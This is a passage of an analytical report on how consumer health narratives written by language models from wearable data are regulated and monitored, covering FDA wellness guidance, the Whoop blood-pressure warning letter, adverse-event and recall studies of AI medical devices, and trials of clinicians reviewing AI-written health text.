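| Narrative | Probable status in the US | Do surveillance duties apply? |
|---|---|---|
| "You slept less this week." | Not a device, because it concerns a healthy lifestyle and no disease | No |
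| "Your heart-rate pattern may reflect stress." | Wellness, if the company markets the app for stress or fitness and makes no medical claims | No, or the FDA does not enforce them |
| "This pattern suggests atrial fibrillation." | Device, because it names a disease and gives a diagnostic output | Yes |

The first sentence is easy to classify, and a mistake in it would probably do little harm. The third is just as easy to classify, because the CDS guidance treats software that detects atrial fibrillation from heart signals as a device even when only clinicians read its output.

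The second sentence is the troubling one because it gives a cause that the data do not establish. If the user's heart rate rose because of a rhythm problem, the sentence offers a comforting explanation for something that needed a doctor. That could do more harm than a false alarm about atrial fibrillation, which would at least send the user to someone able to check. Yet the wellness guidance allows software to relate heart readings to stress. The boundary depends on what the company claims and what the text mentions, so a company can move a narrative across it by making the wording vaguer while the data and the errors stay the same.

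An LLM makes the boundary harder to apply, because one app can produce all three sentences. The company may market the app for sleep and fitness, but the model may still mention atrial fibrillation when a worried user asks about a racing heart. The guidance covers functionality as well as advertising, so that answer could count against the company. However, the guidance does not specify how often a model has to mention a disease before the product stops being a wellness product. The Congressional Research Service notes that the guidance does not specifically address AI-enabled products, including AI analytics that accompany wearables.

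### Whoop's blood pressure feature

The best real test of the boundary so far involved a numerical estimate rather than a written narrative. In 2025 the fitness-band company Whoop added Blood Pressure Insights, which gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure, without FDA clearance. The FDA met with the company twice in May and sent it a warning letter on July 14, published as FDA's *WHOOP, Inc* (2025).

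Whoop argued that the feature served wellness and that the Cures Act therefore excluded it. The FDA replied that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the maker says it is for. It cited a green, yellow and orange gauge that indicated a target range, and the company's phrase "medical-grade health & performance insights". It considered disclaimers insufficient because some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. The FDA also objected to wording that implied a causal link between blood pressure and poor sleep.

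In the letter, the regulator rejected the idea that the feature was low risk and treated reassuring information as a physical danger. A falsely low estimate could reassure a person with hypertension, who might then blame a high reading at the doctor's office on nerves and go untreated. Hypertension often has no symptoms to warn them. Dai and colleagues raised the same worry about chatbots for heart patients.

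Critics thought the FDA had gone too far. *Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025), a post by three lawyers, called its approach aggressive. *WHOOP, There It Is* (Karow, 2026), an analysis by a device consultant, objected that the same logic would make bathroom scales medical devices, because weight is inherently associated with obesity. That is a good argument against the FDA's general principle but a weaker one against its concern about false reassurance, since people can see roughly what they weigh but cannot feel their blood pressure. Karow also criticized Whoop, which sold the feature in its top subscription tier alongside functions that the FDA had cleared as medical.

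Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported in August that Whoop had refused to switch the feature off. Five months later, the new wellness guidance included an example very close to Whoop's product. It treats a wrist-worn wearable that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure as a low-risk wellness product if its blood pressure values are validated and nothing implies medical use. On June 17, 2026, the agency closed the case, citing the updated guidance and Whoop's changes to the product. FDA's letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), applies only to Whoop's product and states that the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements for the feature "as modified".

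It is unclear how much Whoop changed. In January, Karow found little difference beyond the removal of "medical" and "clinical grade" claims, but the company may have done more by June. The closing letter does not explain why the danger of false reassurance no longer counts against the feature. Validation would reduce that danger, but Sullivan and colleagues point out that the guidance sets no minimum standard for it. Aktiia and Apple instead obtained device clearance for blood pressure and hypertension features, which brings complaint and reporting duties. A badly wrong message about blood pressure may therefore lead to an investigation if the product is cleared, but only to an optional customer-service reply if it is not.

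### The European Union's approach

EU law also starts from the maker's intended purpose and excludes software for lifestyle and well-being. In the EU, the first of the three narratives would not be a device, the second probably would not be, and the third would be.

The larger difference is that Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the Medical Device Regulation has no exemption for clinical software whose reasoning a professional can inspect. The rule puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa, the lower-middle risk class, or in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. Both versions of the beta-blocker program would be devices with full surveillance duties, whether or not the nurse could see the readings. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the regulation, including its software rule.

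The EU's more active surveillance is of limited help with most consumer narratives because it requires plans and trend reports only for products with a medical purpose. A company that avoids claiming one in its American marketing can usually do the same in Europe.

### Arguments over the exemptions

Supporters of the wellness policy argue first that most products it covers pose modest risk. Pratt (2026), in *FDA signals softer stance on health devices*, quotes the physician Jorge Nieva, who sees no need for the federal government to regulate fitness trackers or relaxation apps. Another physician, Thomas Kingsley, says the guidance aligns policy with how people in the field already handled these products.

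A user who writes "my watch says five hours but I slept seven" has made a complaint under the device rules, and a service with millions of users could receive thousands of such messages a week. Logging and assessing each one would take staff away from the few that concern a real danger, and a small company might not be able to afford it.

The third argument is about innovation. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Eases Wellness Device Regulation, But Marketing Is Still Key* (2026) describes the policy's aims as faster innovation and predictability for developers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers, so its view is unsurprising. But its point about access is fair, because a free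 explanation of one's own heart data is useful to someone who can't easily see a doctor.

By contrast, John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that regulation should consider what a product does as well as what its maker claims. Henry's *It's time to rethink how wellness apps, devices are regulated* summarises the essay. Whyte accepts lighter rules for tools that mainly support healthy habits, but wants stricter expectations for those that generate individual physiological insights or influence decisions about seeking care. Health narratives often do both. He draws a comparison with dietary supplements, which US law has since 1994 allowed companies to promote for memory or prostate health without the evidence required for drugs. Studies suggest that consumers may still infer some validation despite the disclaimers. Whyte also proposes more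 monitoring after sale for widely adopted products.

Neither side has good figures on harm. A low number of documented injuries from wellness narratives isn't very reassuring, because the exemption removes the duty to collect injury reports, along with the other duties.

The cost argument is also much stronger against requiring approval before sale than against requiring complaint records. Even microscope makers must keep complaint files, but the wellness policy in practice exempts a narrative service with millions of readers. A duty to record only complaints that allege a health consequence would cost far less than full device regulation and would still reveal repeated faults.

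The FDA may revisit some of this. On August 18, 2026, FDA officials published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which includes LLMs, and invited comments until October 19. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market yet uses the technology in a regulated way. The discussion paper proposes judging risk by how far the software goes from informing people towards acting by itself, and by how bad the consequences of a wrong output could be. By the second measure, a reassuring sentence about a heart patient's pulse could rank well above a sleep summary, even though neither names a disease.

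In the paper, the agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for strong monitoring afterwards. That would suit health narratives, whose faults may appear only in ordinary use. But it would apply only to products that count as devices, and the paper does not settle which functions do, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The firm adds that formal policy could be months or years away.

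## What surveillance has found and missed in medical software

Accepting more uncertainty before sale makes sense only if monitoring after sale finds the faults. We can't tell from health narratives whether it does, because the companies that produce them have mostly had no enforced duty to report anything. Other medical software has a longer record. The FDA authorised its first AI devices, two systems that screened for cervical cancer, in 1995, and Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* reported at least 1,357 AI devices on the agency's list. Most of these devices analyse images, signals or test results instead of writing text. But like software that writes health narratives, they can run normally and still give a wrong result.

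### Adverse event reports about AI devices

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched MAUDE for reports about these products. The FDA's list had about 950 entries at the time, and the final dataset covered 823 devices that the agency cleared from 2010 to 2023. All came to market through the 510(k) process, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The team linked the 823 devices to 943 reports, little more than one per device over as many as 14 years.

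A laboratory instrument from bioMérieux that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor from DarioHealth account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, against about 85% for devices without AI. Their breakdown by product type doesn't fit the 98% figure, because the four largest types have 776 reports, or 82%. By either figure, the reports are heavily concentrated in a few products, but it is unclear whether they are more concentrated than reports for devices without AI.

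The two products are not necessarily the worst. Their makers may be more diligent about reporting, as Babic and colleagues point out, and a second test can fairly easily expose a misidentified microbe or a wrong glucose reading. By contrast, a remote patient-monitoring platform had only two reports, both describing a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

The reports are also hard to interpret. About 91% describe malfunctions and 9% injuries. The two people in the dataset who died had used the glucose monitor, but the reports describe both deaths as unrelated to it. One injury report involves a false negative from a HeartFlow heart analysis. The patient later had serious chest pain and needed an urgent procedure, but the company traced the mistake to a human analyst, not the software.

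Many reports lack the facts an investigator would need. None gives the location of the event, 32% omit the date, and 73% don't show whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. DarioHealth wrote in one report that the user had refused to troubleshoot, which left too little information to investigate.

Other counts differ, partly because each team matched reports to AI devices in its own way. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, published in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, covers 691 devices cleared from 1995 to July 2023. It links 489 adverse events (458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death) to only 36 of those devices. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's AI list, and at least 115 of them mentioned problems with software, algorithms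 or programming. So most reports about AI devices may have little to do with AI.

Australian researchers had tested this idea on an earlier set of reports by reading each one and sorting it by cause. The set contained 266 reports from January 2015 to October 2021, covering 25 devices that the researchers had confirmed used machine learning. A single mammography product accounted for 184 of the reports. Problems getting data into the device caused 82% of the events, and most of these problems were mechanical, such as a scan that stopped halfway. Algorithm errors caused 25 events, about 9%.

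Only 18 events (7%) came from how people used the device, but ten of those (56%) led to harm, compared with 13% of the events in which the device was at fault. The numbers are small, and people are probably more likely to report a misunderstanding if it ends badly. Still, five of the cases resemble what could happen with a health narrative. People having a heart attack had checked a home heart monitor, which showed a normal rhythm. The monitor was built to detect irregular rhythms and could not detect a heart attack, so the reading may have been correct. At least one person put off seeking care because of it. The maker attributed these events to user error.

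Those five cases probably reached MAUDE because a heart attack is unmistakable and came soon after the reading. Someone whose irregular rhythm went undiagnosed for a year after a reassuring message would have much less reason to connect the delay to the message.

A sharp rise in reports can leave the cause unclear. Reuters examined TruDi, a navigation system that shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are. TruDi had been on the market for about three years when its maker added AI in 2021, and in that time the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The agency has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury. The increase is a good reason to investigate,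 but without the number of operations before and after the change, it does not show that surgery with TruDi became more dangerous.

### What recalls add

A complaint records what one person believes went wrong, while a recall shows that a company has accepted that a product needs correcting, and usually shows why and how many units are affected.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues, in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%) in 182 recall events. The researchers counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so a fault shared by several products counts several times. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, accounting for 109 events and about 935,000 units. Delayed or lost functions, which a user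 would more readily recognise as a breakdown, came next with 44 events.

About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the proportion for all 510(k) devices. This suggests many of the faults were there from the start, and testing before sale could have found some of them. For many of the recalled devices, the FDA's public summaries reported no clinical validation, which means testing a device on past patient data or in a prospective trial. After adjusting for type of company, clearance year and specialty, Lee and colleagues found that the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

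That result doesn't prove that validation prevents recalls. A company that skips validation may also be less careful in other ways, and some companies may have done tests that don't appear in the summaries. The odds of a recall were also 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors press such companies to launch quickly. But larger companies may also sell more units, which gives faults more chances to appear, and the analysis did not adjust for sales. A US health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

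In the most recent update, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices to August 2024 and combined MAUDE with safety notices that makers had issued in 18 European countries. Makers had recalled 43 of the devices, half of them within about 15 months of authorisation. For 22 of the 43, the team found no MAUDE report or European notice. The *JAMA Health Forum* paper similarly reports no linked adverse event for 26 of its 40 recalled devices.

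Some of these gaps may be matching errors, because Ren and colleagues searched by the names of makers and devices, which people spell in many ways. But a maker can also find a fault in its own tests, or through a support call that doesn't meet the threshold for reporting to the FDA. Anyone who judged these products by their public reports would have thought they had no problems.

The evidence on clinical studies is weaker here than in Lee and colleagues' work. Makers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other characteristics, the clearest remaining link to recall was for devices with no public information on whether a study existed. Their risk of recall at any given time was about 1.4 times as high, but the plausible range of 0.8 to 3.5 includes no difference.

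Makers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem, compared with 31 of the other 872. In the model, the risk of recall was about 3.3 times as high for devices with a usage problem, though the range was again wide, from just under 1 to nearly 11. This fits the Australian finding that misuse is rare in reports but disproportionately serious.

Recalls begin only after someone has found a fault, and they can stay open for years. Lee and colleagues counted 182 recall events, of which 108 were still open when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years. They did not count software updates that makers had not labeled as recalls. A company that writes health narratives can change its model or code overnight, and if it doesn't label the change as a recall, outsiders may never learn that earlier narratives were faulty.

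### Hospital alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

To learn how long a software fault can last without a complaint, researchers need a daily record of what the software did. Hospitals have such records for clinical decision support (CDS) alerts, which remind a doctor to order a test or warn about a drug. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. For each alert, they used ordinary days to estimate how often it should have appeared, allowing for weekends and gradual growth, and compared that estimate with how often it did appear.

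| Alert | Cause of the fault | Duration | Estimated effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's internal code changed but the rule did not | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 alerts missing | By chance, during a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added stray conditions to the rule | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing | Researchers saw a gap in a graph |
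| Many alerts at once | A software upgrade | About three days | 859,182 extra alerts | Users reported it immediately |
| Antiplatelet drugs for heart patients | An outside drug-classification service failed | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Users reported it almost immediately |

Users quickly noticed the faults that produced too many alerts. After the upgrade, for example, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy contained obviously wrong suggestions for mammograms and Pap smears. Nobody seems to have noticed the missing alerts, although the faults that caused them lasted for years.

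The amiodarone fault was especially hard to see. Amiodarone treats abnormal heart rhythms but can damage the thyroid, so the hospital wanted patients taking it to have a thyroid test every year. When the drug's code changed from 40 to 7099, existing patients kept the old code and their doctors still got reminders. New patients had the new code, which the reminder rule did not include. The reminder was only for people who had taken the drug for at least a year, so nothing changed for the first 12 months. Reminders then fell slowly as old patients stopped the drug and new ones started. Over the whole period, the alert still appeared about 71% as often as it should have. A doctor who saw no reminder would have assumed that the patient did not need a test.

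The discovery led the team to graph all 201 active alerts, and they immediately noticed the gap in lead testing, which had lasted from 2009 to 2011. Someone had accidentally added conditions about sex and smoking to a rule for two-year-olds, and someone later removed them. Neither change was in the log that staff kept by hand, and the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to work out what had happened.

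These four cases come from one hospital, but a larger collection has the same pattern. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, by Wright, Ai and colleagues, describes 68 cases from 14 sites across the United States. Users reported 37 of them, and analysts found 17 by examining how often alerts appeared. In 33 cases an alert appeared when it shouldn't have, and in 18 it failed to appear when it should have. The true share of missing alerts is probably higher, because most cases came from interviews and surveys, and staff could describe only the faults they knew about. At one hospital, a service that checked orders for scans stopped returning results for four days. Its alerts fell from over 1,000 a day to none, but no one complained, and the failure was caught by an automated monitor.

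In *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (2022), Wright, Nelson and colleagues described nine more malfunctions, again including both false and missing alerts. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025), Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues set out to screen a health system's alerts for malfunctions instead of waiting for doctors to report them.

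A health narrative that discusses sleep but omits a rising heart rate is the consumer equivalent of a missing alert. The doctor in Boston at least had training and a patient's chart. A user at home who never learns that their heart rate rose doesn't know there is anything to complain about, which adds to the other reasons users of narratives seldom complain.

### Errors that look normal, develop slowly or show only in aggregate

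A report depends on someone noticing that something is wrong, connecting it with the device and knowing where to send the information. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a 2024 plan for a systematic review, lists failures at each of these points as reasons for under-reporting, along with a common culture of not reporting. A plausible wrong answer is usually harder to notice than a broken scanner or a mammogram reminder for a baby boy.

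Some errors can't be seen in any single case, however attentive the user is. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells a patient there is an 80% chance of a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still have been right, because there was a 20% chance of no disease. But if it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, the device is badly wrong, because about 80 should have had it. Each of the 70 healthy patients could still reasonably believe they were among the 20%, so none has grounds for a report.

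The sentence "Your heart-rate pattern may reflect stress" is even harder to check because it contains no number. If one user's raised heart rate turns out to come from a rhythm disorder, the company can fairly reply that it only said "may". To judge whether the sentence was a sensible guess, reviewers would need the later diagnoses of thousands of users who received it.

Gradual change causes similar trouble. Babic and colleagues distinguish concept drift, in which the relationship between the measurements and the outcome changes, from covariate shift, in which only the mix of people changes. If an app built for runners becomes popular with heart patients, a resting heart rate of 50, which was a sign of fitness in the runners, more often reflects a beta-blocker in the new users. The app's praise for their fitness becomes less accurate month by month, with no failure on any particular day.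 Babic and colleagues also want makers to check algorithmic stability, which means that similar patients should get similar results. A user cannot judge this without seeing a similar person's result.

Babic and colleagues propose that makers send the FDA an update every three months if they have significantly changed the training data or the conditions in which people use the device. Makers would also test for instability by comparing pairs of similar patients, and report performance for different demographic groups. To improve the existing reports, they suggest stricter quality control and an independent investigation of serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report. They also support labels, modelled on nutrition labels, that tell users which groups the developers trained and tested the software on.

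The quarterly updates address the right problem because they make someone look for errors that no individual can see. But they depend on the maker noticing that its users have changed, and three months is a long time for a service that may revise its model more often. Independent investigation before filing could also delay reports that are already often late. Users can learn from a label that the developers tested the software only on younger people, but not that its accuracy has since declined.

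The FDA would also need people to read the updates. Current and former staff told Reuters that the agency's main resource for assessing the safety of medical AI, a unit of about 40 AI scientists, lost about 15 of them in early 2025. The health department said it was recruiting.

### Whether few reports mean few harms

AI devices may generate few reports because they do little harm. The *JAMA Health Forum* paper notes that they have lower rates of adverse events and recalls than other 510(k) devices, which include surgical and implantable products. About 77% of the devices in its sample are for radiology, where a specialist normally looks at the image too and may correct the software's errors without any harm to the patient. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm, adds that relatively few AI devices are used outside radiology, which partly explains the low report counts there. Makers also sometimes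 report too much, as in the HeartFlow case. In the data that Lee and colleagues analysed, about 92% of devices had not been recalled five years after clearance.

These are reasonable points, and nothing in the reports or recalls shows that AI devices cause widespread hidden injury. The hospital studies show only that software can fail thousands of times without anyone complaining. They did not measure how many patients were harmed as a result, and one patient could account for many of the missing alerts.

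Checking a random sample of narratives, as described earlier, could settle the matter, but more reports would not. Suppose a service sends a million narratives a month and receives 20 complaints about serious errors. Two very different situations could produce that number.

| | Serious errors | Share reported | Complaints | Errors expected in a random 2,000 narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few errors | 40 | 50% | 20 | 0.08 |
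| Many unreported errors | 10,000 | 0.2% | 20 | 20 |

If experts with access to the underlying readings check 2,000 narratives and find 15 or 20 serious errors, the first explanation is no longer credible. If they find none, and they are able to recognise such errors, the second explanation is very unlikely.

The company could also take past faults it discovered by other means and count the complaints that arrived before each discovery. In the four-day hospital outage, roughly 4,000 alerts were missing and nobody complained. A few dozen such comparisons would give a rough idea of which faults users report.

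To measure harm, the company would have to track what happened to users afterwards. With their consent, it could take users with an unexplained rise in heart rate and compare how long they took to see a doctor when their narrative mentioned stress and when it didn't. Users who received different wording may also differ in other ways, so a randomised comparison of two cautious versions would be more convincing. If both groups sought care equally quickly and had similar diagnoses, that would be evidence that the stress explanation does little harm.

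Sampling is the cheapest of these methods, but its accuracy depends on what share of the serious errors reviewers recognise. If they recognise a quarter, they will find about five in the second situation instead of 20. Finding five would still rule out the first situation, but the company would conclude that it sends out 2,500 seriously faulty narratives a month when it really sends out 10,000.

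## How well clinicians catch errors in machine-written health text

To measure reviewer sensitivity, researchers need to know where the errors are, which is simplest if they plant the errors themselves. Biro and colleagues did this in a 2025 simulation, which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* summarises. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area each read 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies. Four of the drafts contained wrong facts or harmful omissions. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the edits addressed the errors.

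On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, a reviewer sensitivity of about one-third. Each of the four faulty drafts got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician fixed all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use. A service that only surveyed these physicians would have had little sign that they were missing errors.

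The study was small, and physicians may read more carefully when a real patient will get the reply. But more than a fifth of these drafts were faulty. Reviewers of a good commercial system would encounter errors much less often, and staying alert is probably harder when an error turns up only once in several hundred texts.

Clinicians often edit AI drafts in everyday use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilots nearly all AI drafts needed changes before clinicians could send them. *Ambient AI in primary care* describes a survey of British general practitioners, 141 of whom used AI to write up their consultations. About 41% of those users said they corrected nearly every note, and 16% corrected a tenth of them or fewer. But these figures don't measure how many errors clinicians catch, since a doctor could reword the greeting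 in every draft and still miss a wrong dose.

Human review has worked much better on some texts. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, cites research in which human reviewers cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a misheard word often produces a sentence that makes no sense, and a clinician who was at the appointment may remember what the patient said. An LLM's errors are usually plausible, and the reviewer of a health narrative may never have met the user.

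### Why the errors are hard to see

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give the example of a summary that turns "possible drug reaction" into "drug allergy". Both are ordinary medical phrases, so a reader would need the original record to see that the doctor was unsure. In an evaluation they cite, 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically relevant. The average potential for harm was low, and newer models probably do better.

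In theory, omissions are even harder to notice, because there is no text to question. They may also be the most common kind of error. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI-written clinical notes, cites an earlier audit of five products in which omissions made up 76% of the errors. The new audit found a much smaller share, partly because its checking procedure confirmed suspected omissions far less often than suspected inventions.

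Another paper on clinical notes, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), collects published figures on how many omissions people catch.

| Reviewers and task | Share of omissions caught |
|---|---|
| Physicians in a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues | About a quarter to a third |
| Clinicians with the source document open beside the text | 50.4% |
| Radiologists looking for missing words that the rest of the report gives away | 61.8% on average, from 42% to 92% |

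Biro's physicians were poor at catching both wrong facts and omissions, and they caught the two at about the same rate, so the evidence that omissions are especially hard for people to catch is weaker than the theoretical case. The clinicians who had the source open did better but still missed half. They also had a different task, and the paper treats their figure as an optimistic upper limit.

People also defer more to an AI's output as it becomes harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. A reviewer can read "you slept 5.4 hours a night" in two seconds, but to find out that it is wrong, they have to open the table, notice that Thursday is missing, add up the hours for the other six nights and divide by six.

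### Raters with and without the wearable record

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models*, trained a small language model to turn two weeks to two months of Fitbit records into sleep advice. Five medical students rated 90 of its texts from 1 to 5 on 16 items, with three students scoring each text. The students did not see the wearable records. The average score was 4.99 for safety and 4.74 for readability. Every section scored 5.00 for consistency, which measured only whether the text contradicted itself.

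In a later round, five physicians and medical students compared the small model with two other systems, including the commercial GPT Health, on 30 people's records. This time the raters could see the records, and they scored two new items: whether every statement about the person's data matched the record, and whether the advice was based on it. GPT Health averaged 4.90 for safety but only 4.08 for data accuracy, while the small model scored 5.00 for safety and 4.98 for data accuracy.

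GPT Health was not in the first round, so it is unclear how raters would have scored it without the data. The second round still shows that a text can score nearly perfectly on safety while getting the person's data wrong. For the safety item, raters judged whether the text contained anything out of scope or anything that could cause harm if followed, and advice to spend longer in bed passes that test for almost anyone.

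One error that Tan and colleagues describe involves this advice. GPT-5.6 Sol, which they tested separately, told a 69-year-old woman to allow more time for sleep. Her 33-day record showed that she already spent about 70 minutes more in bed than asleep, mostly lying awake after first falling asleep. The advice did not address her problem, which was interrupted sleep. Checking the figures would probably not have exposed the mistake, because 99% of the numbers GPT-5.6 Sol stated across the test cases appeared in the records.

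| Question about the advice to the 69-year-old | Reader with only the text | Reader with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Is it clear and polite? | Can judge | Can judge |
| Is it obviously dangerous? | Can judge | Can judge |
| Are the stated figures hers? | Cannot judge | Can judge |
| Does she sleep too little because she goes to bed too late? | Cannot judge, unless the text also gives her time in bed | Can judge |
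| Did the text leave out a more important pattern? | Cannot judge | Can judge |

High agreement between raters doesn't make up for missing data. In the first round, two raters scored the same item within one point of each other 92.4% of the time. Gwet's AC2, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.92 out of a possible 1, but Krippendorff's alpha, another standard measure, was only 0.24. The two differ so much because nearly all the scores were high. Raters who gave every text a five without reading it would agree perfectly. Alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance from the overall mix of scores, and a low value means the raters seldom picked out the same texts as weak.

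The study has other limits as a guide to review. The raters came from the research team, although in the second round they weren't told which system had written each text. The records were all complete, with no gap like the missing Thursday. Because the team planted no errors, the ratings can't be used to calculate reviewers' sensitivity.

### What wrong advice does to a physician's judgement

Even a reviewer who has all the data usually sees them alongside the model's interpretation, which can change how the reviewer reads them. Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this effect in a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and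 could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the physician's first-choice diagnosis, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

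Following a wrong recommendation probably lowered scores by more than this. The scores appear to cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice, and only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. However, the comparison group had correct advice, so the 14 points combine the harm from wrong advice with the loss of good advice. The trial had no group working without AI to separate the two. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy below its baseline.

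Experience helps clinicians catch AI errors, but even very experienced ones miss many. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. An error rate of 12 in 40 is high for a real product, and the suggestions were categories rather than prose. The review calls it plausible that fluent, confident text strengthens the bias toward accepting AI suggestions, but found no study that tested this directly.

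A study of heart recordings is closer to the 70-year-old's case. Software that reads electrocardiograms had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, and clinicians, who could have looked at the tracing themselves, accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting, according to *Black Box Warning*, a paper on LLMs in infectious disease care.

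### Warnings that reviewers learn to ignore

A service might use software to flag suspicious passages for its reviewers. Suppose 10 of 1,000 narratives contain a serious error, and the software flags eight of them along with about 50 (5%) of the 990 sound ones. Roughly six of every seven flags are false alarms. Hospital staff who see many irrelevant alerts tend to override them without reading, a habit known as alert fatigue, and reviewers of narratives could easily do the same. If they dismiss half the flags unread, they will probably look at only four of the ten serious errors.

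Making the software more sensitive could make this worse. At a 10% false-alarm rate, it might flag nine of the faulty narratives, but it would also flag 99 sound ones. If reviewers responded by dismissing two-thirds of the flags, they would look at three serious errors instead of four.

False warnings can also mislead the people who do read them. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which erroneous alerts during electronic prescribing increased the total number of prescribing errors. The absence of a flag can reassure reviewers, as with the missing reminders in Boston, so they may give an unflagged error less attention than they would have without the software.

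### When clinicians and AI do better together

These trials do not show that clinicians would be better off without AI. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports on 70 American physicians who worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. They were randomised either to see the AI's analysis first or to write down their own answers before seeing it, after which they could revise. Physicians averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI came second and 85% when it came first.

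An earlier trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, randomised 92 practising physicians to answer five cases with or without the model. Those with the model performed better on several tasks and made safer decisions, Mitchell reported for the hospital that ran the study (*Better Together*, 2025). *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises two meta-analyses from 2026 in which clinicians with an LLM outperformed clinicians alone, on average, on several diagnostic outcomes. The benefit varied widely, and the risk of publication bias was substantial.

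In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's unaided answers averaged 87%, so a physician who simply copied them would have gained 12 points. A higher average among physicians using AI is therefore poor evidence that they catch its mistakes. Medical Economics, a trade publication, reports on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physician-AI teams did not outperform the AI alone. It also reports that highly trained experts are especially prone to overriding algorithmic advice that is better than their own. Such experts would sometimes introduce errors into sound narratives when reviewing them.

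Physicians in the group that saw the AI second scored higher on the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases after reading its analysis, and lower in 8%. When clinicians review AI-written text, they give the second opinion instead, and it still matters how often that opinion makes an answer better or worse.

### Whether the clinician and the model make the same mistakes

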